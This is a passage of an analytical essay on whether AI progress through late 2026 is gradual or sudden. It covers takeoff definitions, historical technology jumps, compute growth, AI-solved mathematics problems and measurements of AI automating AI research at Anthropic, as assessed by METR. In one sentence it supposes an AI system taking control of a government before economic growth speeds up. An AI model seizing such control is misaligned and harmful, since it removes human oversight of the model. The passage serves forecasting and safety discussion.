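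Population growth did change regime, but the change was a gradual slowdown that began in the 1960s, more than sixty years before the date at which the curve becomes infinite. So such a date doesn't show whether the new regime will be more or less stable than the old one. In one of Roodman's simulations, explosive growth uses up natural resources and gives way to an equally fast collapse.

How far growth follows the curve depends on where the limit lies. In the example with an r of 2, a limit at 2 would stop the growth in year 5, after a rise that few people would find remarkable. A limit at 1,000 would stop it four days before the end of year 10. Ord thinks a hyperbola can be a good model even if it holds only briefly, because most of the growth happens near the end. A real limit would probably slow the growth gradually instead of stopping it abruptly, but the steep part could still come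 first.

Someone who went away for five weeks at year 9.9 would miss nine-tenths of that thousandfold rise, even though A never doubled in a single day.

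## Whether progress up to late 2026 has been gradual or sudden

Smooth growth can become runaway growth, but researchers need measurements to determine whether AI is on such a path. If a singularity requires a sudden event, some measure of technology or the economy should jump when it happens. If ordinary progress is enough, the same measures may rise for years without a jump, and people will disagree about when the change began.

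### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano, who expects a slow takeoff, defined "slow" in 2018 to mean that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, and would likewise double in eight years before it doubled in two. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, uses this definition in place of vaguer descriptions of takeoffs as lasting decades or days.

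Even in a slow takeoff, a four-year doubling needs growth of about 19 percent a year, which is faster than China has grown in any year since its market reforms began in 1978. The test is whether the world would go through a few years of such growth before something faster began. Christiano thinks it would, because he expects somebody to build very powerful AI before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI. He guessed that the weaker kind might raise growth to 50 percent a year, and that it would arrive years rather than months before the stronger kind.

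Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems will come first but doubts that they will last long enough to matter. Similarly, an hour before physicists started the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction in Chicago in 1942, their pile of uranium and graphite could almost sustain one. Christiano takes this possibility seriously, and later put the chance of a fast takeoff by his own test at about 30 percent.

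The historical record partly supports his view. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found none since about 3000 BC, and estimates of output before then are mostly guesswork. By this standard, the industrial revolution was a slow takeoff, even though it changed nearly everything about how people worked.

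Christiano also answered Yudkowsky's argument from human evolution, in which small changes to an ape's brain produced a species that builds cities. He replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill at technology or science, or for passing on what they had learned. The easy improvements in these abilities had not yet been made, so a few simple changes could make chimpanzees' relatives vastly better at them. Humans are also better at the tasks chimpanzees did evolve for, but by much less. AI companies, by contrast, try to make their systems useful, so they should find the easy improvements in usefulness early and then progress fairly smoothly.

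This is a good reply if companies have been aiming at the ability that matters. For years they trained language models mainly to predict text, and any skill the models had in mathematics was a by-product. An ability that nobody has been trying to improve can improve very quickly once somebody tries. Christiano's argument therefore gives a reason to expect smooth progress in AI systems' skill at AI research only from when companies began to train them for it.

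### Jumps in older technologies

A technical measure could jump long before world output did. To find out how often this happens, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* collected 21 case studies and examined 38 related trends. The researchers measured each possible jump by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to get as far. If the largest ship had been growing by 100 tons a year and a new one beat the record by 12,000 tons, the jump would equal 120 years of earlier progress. They called a jump substantial if it equaled at least ten years of earlier progress, and large if it equaled at least a hundred.

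*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a summary covering 37 trends, reports 88 substantial jumps, of which 39 were large. But old records are patchy, and some of these jumps may only reflect missing data or a trend that was hard to identify. Only ten events, including the first nuclear weapons and the steamship *Great Eastern*, produced a large jump that clearly broke with the past.

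The sample is biased towards jumps because the researchers chose trends that they thought might contain large ones. AI Impacts (2015) therefore treats the result as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar technologies, and warns that the data probably contain many small errors. Finding only ten clear cases in thousands of years, even in this sample, is evidence that any particular technology will advance gradually, but it doesn't rule out a jump in AI. Nuclear weapons produced a jump because a chain reaction either sustains itself or dies out, and an intelligence explosion might work in the same way.

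A jump can also have little effect. The George Washington Bridge, another of the ten, nearly doubled the record for the longest span when it opened in 1931, but its main effect was faster travel between New York and New Jersey.

### Computing power and output

Computing power, the main physical input to AI, has grown very fast without any recent jump. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. This is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. In November, Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had grown 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026. It attributed this largely to newer chips and expects the pace to slow.

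World output is not growing nearly fast enough for either of Christiano's doublings. It has recently grown at about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Even if output per worker in the United States grew at twice its long-run rate of 1.6 percent a year, that would be only about a sixth of the rate a four-year doubling requires.

These figures are evidence against the claim that a singularity has already transformed the economy. They are weaker evidence that one hasn't begun, because firms can spend years reorganising around a new technology before output rises, as factories did with electricity. Some critics of Christiano's test add that AI could put human affairs past the point of no return before growth speeds up. For example, an AI system could take control of a government without first raising output.

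Growth figures might give little warning of even a slow takeoff. The LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI can do everything people do, so total output is human output plus AI output. If human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year, the economy develops as follows.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
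| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 7% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 100% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | |

Total output almost exactly doubles in the first four years, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling. The economy therefore meets Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, even though its growth rate rises from ordinary to 100 percent a year in four years. AI output grows by the same factor every year, and its rise seems sudden only because it starts out tiny compared with the rest of the economy.

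In this example, the dividing line is roughly a threefold yearly increase in AI output. If output grew faster than that, the one-year doubling would come first. Of Epoch AI's two figures, 2.5-fold growth would therefore produce a slow takeoff and 4.6-fold growth a fast one. Nobody knows which figure AI output would follow, if either, and machines can't yet do everything that people do. But even though computing power grows smoothly, we can't use its growth to predict which kind of takeoff to expect.

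### Open problems in mathematics

Progress in mathematics looks much more sudden. In the summer of 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof. Scientific American reported that no language model came close to solving them all, and concluded that AI was not about to replace mathematicians. As late as August, a writer at the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI's models had solved at most 1 to 5 percent of the conjectures the company tried. By then, AI had solved 3 of the 50 problems in a set that Epoch AI maintains, mostly the less interesting ones.

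Then on 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent were full solutions and another 27 percent settled special cases. The average result took about three hours of the computing available to an ordinary subscriber to ChatGPT's most expensive plan, and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

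On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed, and many mathematicians thought it was the most important open problem in their subject. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day.

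djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had fallen. Mathematicians and machines had resolved 32 in the previous six months. The record for a whole year had been four, and the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 had brought fewer than 32 altogether.

By AI Impacts' method, those six months equaled more than 34 years of earlier progress. That counts as a substantial jump, but a large one would need a century's worth. Calling it a single jump is also generous, since the 32 results came from many separate proofs. Still, this is the best evidence in the record for sudden change. Counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, djbinder found, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The AI solutions were therefore not mostly lucky finds from fast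 searches for a counterexample that disproves a conjecture.

The Riemann proof by itself is weaker evidence of a jump than its fame suggests. Any famous problem that gets solved is solved on a particular day, however gradually people approached it. There was also at least one intermediate step. The October release, six weeks before the full proof, included a weaker relative of the hypothesis known as Quasi-Riemann. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' first responses, Tim Santens wrote that he had thought of Quasi-Riemann as "complete science fiction".

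Those responses also bear on Kevin Kelly's view that people living through a great change could not notice it. Mathematicians noticed within two days, though people outside mathematics mostly carried on as before. The mathematician Roman Sauer wrote "I am stunned" after recognising a favourite trick of his, and two papers that used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems.

The first version of the Riemann proof had 17 million lines, which would take almost 78 years to read at a line a minute for ten hours a day. Five days later, a version of 76,000 lines appeared, which would take just over four months at the same pace. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed the shorter version with his own computer checks. This is mild evidence against the view that machine mathematics has passed out of human reach. It favours Vinge's comparison with explaining today's world to Mark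 Twain over his comparison with explaining it to a goldfish, although someone could read every line of the proof without understanding why the theorem is true.

### How steady ability can produce a flood of results

Suppose a student scores 1 percent on a monthly test with a pass mark of 50, and gains one point a month. The student would fail for four years and then pass. Someone who saw only the pass-or-fail results would think the student had learned everything in a month.

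When there are many problems of different difficulty, the same effect produces many solutions in a short time. In a hypothetical example, a machine faces 4,000 open problems, about as many as OpenAI posed for its October release, and solves every one whose difficulty is no higher than its ability. The difficulties follow a bell curve centred on 130, with about two-thirds between 120 and 140. The machine starts with an ability of 100 and gains ten points every six months.

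| Month | Ability | Problems solved so far | Solved in the last six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5 | |
| 6 | 110 | 91 | 86 |
| 12 | 120 | 635 | 544 |
| 18 | 130 | 2,000 | 1,365 |
| 24 | 140 | 3,365 | 1,365 |
| 30 | 150 | 3,909 | 544 |

The machine improves by the same amount in every row, but mathematicians see few results in the first six months and almost sixteen times as many in the third six months. The rate later falls to two-fifths of its peak because few problems are left. This decline doesn't mean the machine has stopped improving, just as the earlier rise didn't mean it was improving faster.

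OpenAI's model fully solved about 6 percent of the problems OpenAI posed, which would put it between the second and third rows. It also solved special cases of about a hundred problems, which fits a steady rise in ability, since there should then always be many problems that the machine can nearly solve. If its ability had jumped from far below what the problems required to far above it, there would have been few near misses.

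Whether the machine's mathematical ability grew "steadily" depends on how it is measured. Mathematical ability has no standard unit, and a different scale could make the same record look like a leap, as with chess ratings. Chips and dollars don't have this problem, because nobody chose their units to make the curve look smooth. Those inputs grew without a jump while the results came within a short time, which is how a gradual cause can have an abrupt effect.

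Gradual progress could still produce a singularity. If there is a level of ability at which machines can improve themselves without people, steady progress could reach it without a noticeable jump.

### AI that does AI research

The best place to look for that threshold is inside the AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee it, and where their computing power goes. Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI R&D work in August, up from under 1 percent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

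IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic arrived at the figure that Claude leads 26 percent of its internal AI research and development. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work logs, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. "Leading" means that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. More than 90 percent of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, and none of it was fully autonomous.

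Claude was thus grading Claude, so there is reason for some caution about the exact figure. A bigger problem is that the figure counts tasks above a pass mark, and a modest improvement could move many tasks from "collaboration" to "leading" at once. The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months therefore doesn't show that Claude became 26 times as good at research, or how much faster research went. If Claude's share of the work had taken no time and the rest had gone at its old pace, the whole would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast.

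Other measures show quick but fairly even progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude and a human researcher each chose the next step at difficult points in real projects. Claude's record against the human rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026, or two to three points a month.

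The Next Web also gives the best-known measure, which comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person and measures the longest tasks that AI can reliably complete. In March 2024, that length was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3. The length AI can handle used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four, so yearly growth has gone from a little over threefold to eightfold. This growth has accelerated without a sudden jump.

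A sudden jump in ability might now be hard to see. METR found that one of Anthropic's models could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR's existing tasks could measure. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were growing fast and getting harder to measure. When models get nearly everything on a test right, the test can no longer show a jump, so seeing no jump in late 2026 is weaker evidence for gradual progress than it was a year or two earlier.

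The most direct evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on its models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the team's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team found that growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

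The estimate of "twice" ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Readers also can't check much of the evidence, because Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. But if the central estimate is right, the research loop that Sam Altman called "larval" in 2025 had grown enough for an outsider to measure.

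A detail in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) fits the gradual view especially well. Anthropic had set a threshold to give early warning of danger from automated research. METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Although Anthropic had set the threshold in advance and was watching for it, informed people with access to private data still couldn't agree months later on whether a model had crossed it. Vinge said that the start of a soft takeoff would be open to dispute in this way.

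### Naam's case against an explosion

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve itself but denies that this amounts to an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimates that this feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

Suppose an improvement in AI speeds up research just enough to produce a further improvement one-fifth as large, with the same people and computers. That improvement produces another one-fifth its own size, and so on. The series adds up to only 1.25 times the first improvement, and then progress stops until somebody adds more researchers or chips. If each improvement produced another of the same size, the series would never end. Naam estimates that today's feedback loop has between a tenth and a fifth of the strength it would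 need for that.

His reasons are mostly about diminishing returns. Real research is harder than the tests AI systems do well on. New ideas get harder to find, so even keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing. In Ord's terms, β is bigger than λ. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

METR's assessment, published less than six weeks later, is the best reply to that last point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. He adds that, by naive extrapolation, AI that can improve itself without people is less than a year away.

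The reply weakens Naam's evidence more than his conclusion. If Anthropic's pace has risen from 1 to 2, and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, then the pace would be about 1.2 without AI. The loop has therefore added a good deal, but one doubling could come from either a single boost or the start of a runaway loop. Telling them apart requires a second measurement. If the pace is still about 2 a year from now, Naam will look right, and if it is 4 with no extra growth in computing power, he probably won't.

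The mathematical results of October and November also came after his essay. They don't refute it, since he had already granted that machines were superhuman in some narrow fields, and proving theorems differs from designing AI systems. But they make a related doubt of his less important. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) questioned whether large numbers of agents working in parallel could bring dramatic gains. OpenAI used too little computing on each October result to have run a swarm of agents, so the results must have come mainly from better models.

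Lambert (2026), another sceptic, argued in *Lossy self-improvement* in March that self-improvement was real but would not lead to a fast takeoff. He expected rapid progress for a year or more, but found it hard to imagine language models taking another big step, and wasn't sure what they would master that year apart from coding and operating computers through typed commands. By autumn they had added research mathematics to those skills. A big step in one subject is not a takeoff, so his main argument could still be correct.

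The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he concedes that today's models lack basic abilities to learn, that this makes them less productive, and that it is "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 could already automate all office work. He and Naam describe the AI systems of 2026 in rather similar terms but disagree about the next four years.

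The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, was agnostic about an intelligence explosion and wondered how much it mattered. He wrote in his introduction that AI in 2040 would look godlike "whether or not it explodes into an actual god in 2027". In November, Smith (2026) went further in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, saying that the explosion was probably the wrong focus for discussions of AI safety. This is close to the view that steady progress can produce a singularity. If machines far surpass people in every field by 2040, people will have to live with the result whether it took fifteen years or a few days, though the speed still affects what anyone can do about it beforehand.

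### Sudden, or only faster than expected

AI progress may feel sudden to people who lived through 2026 because they had expected less. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. Members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies overestimated it, and only slightly.

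Some of these misses look like errors about a growth rate. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it had reached $100 billion by July. Even if a company's sales grow at a constant percentage, they will exceed the forecast of anyone who guesses that percentage too low. Naam also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

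Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted a score of 32 percent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, the test that Jack Clark cited in his lecture. Models reached 94 percent by September. Steady improvement could produce a rise this fast because a test score, like a count of solved problems, depends on pass marks. Suppose the odds of a right answer had grown by the same percentage each month from late 2024, when the score was 2 percent. In the first six months, a forecaster would have seen the score rise by only about eight points, to 10 percent. It would later have gone from 20 to 80 percent in about nine months.

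Todd's scores therefore favour neither a sudden singularity nor a gradual one. They count more heavily against the expectation that AI would develop at the pace of an ordinary technology, at least inside the companies that make it. Skilled forecasters' errors over 18 months don't show that Vinge's horizon, past which prediction fails, is close, because the heads of the AI companies made nearly correct forecasts for the same period. Most people had used the wrong growth rate.
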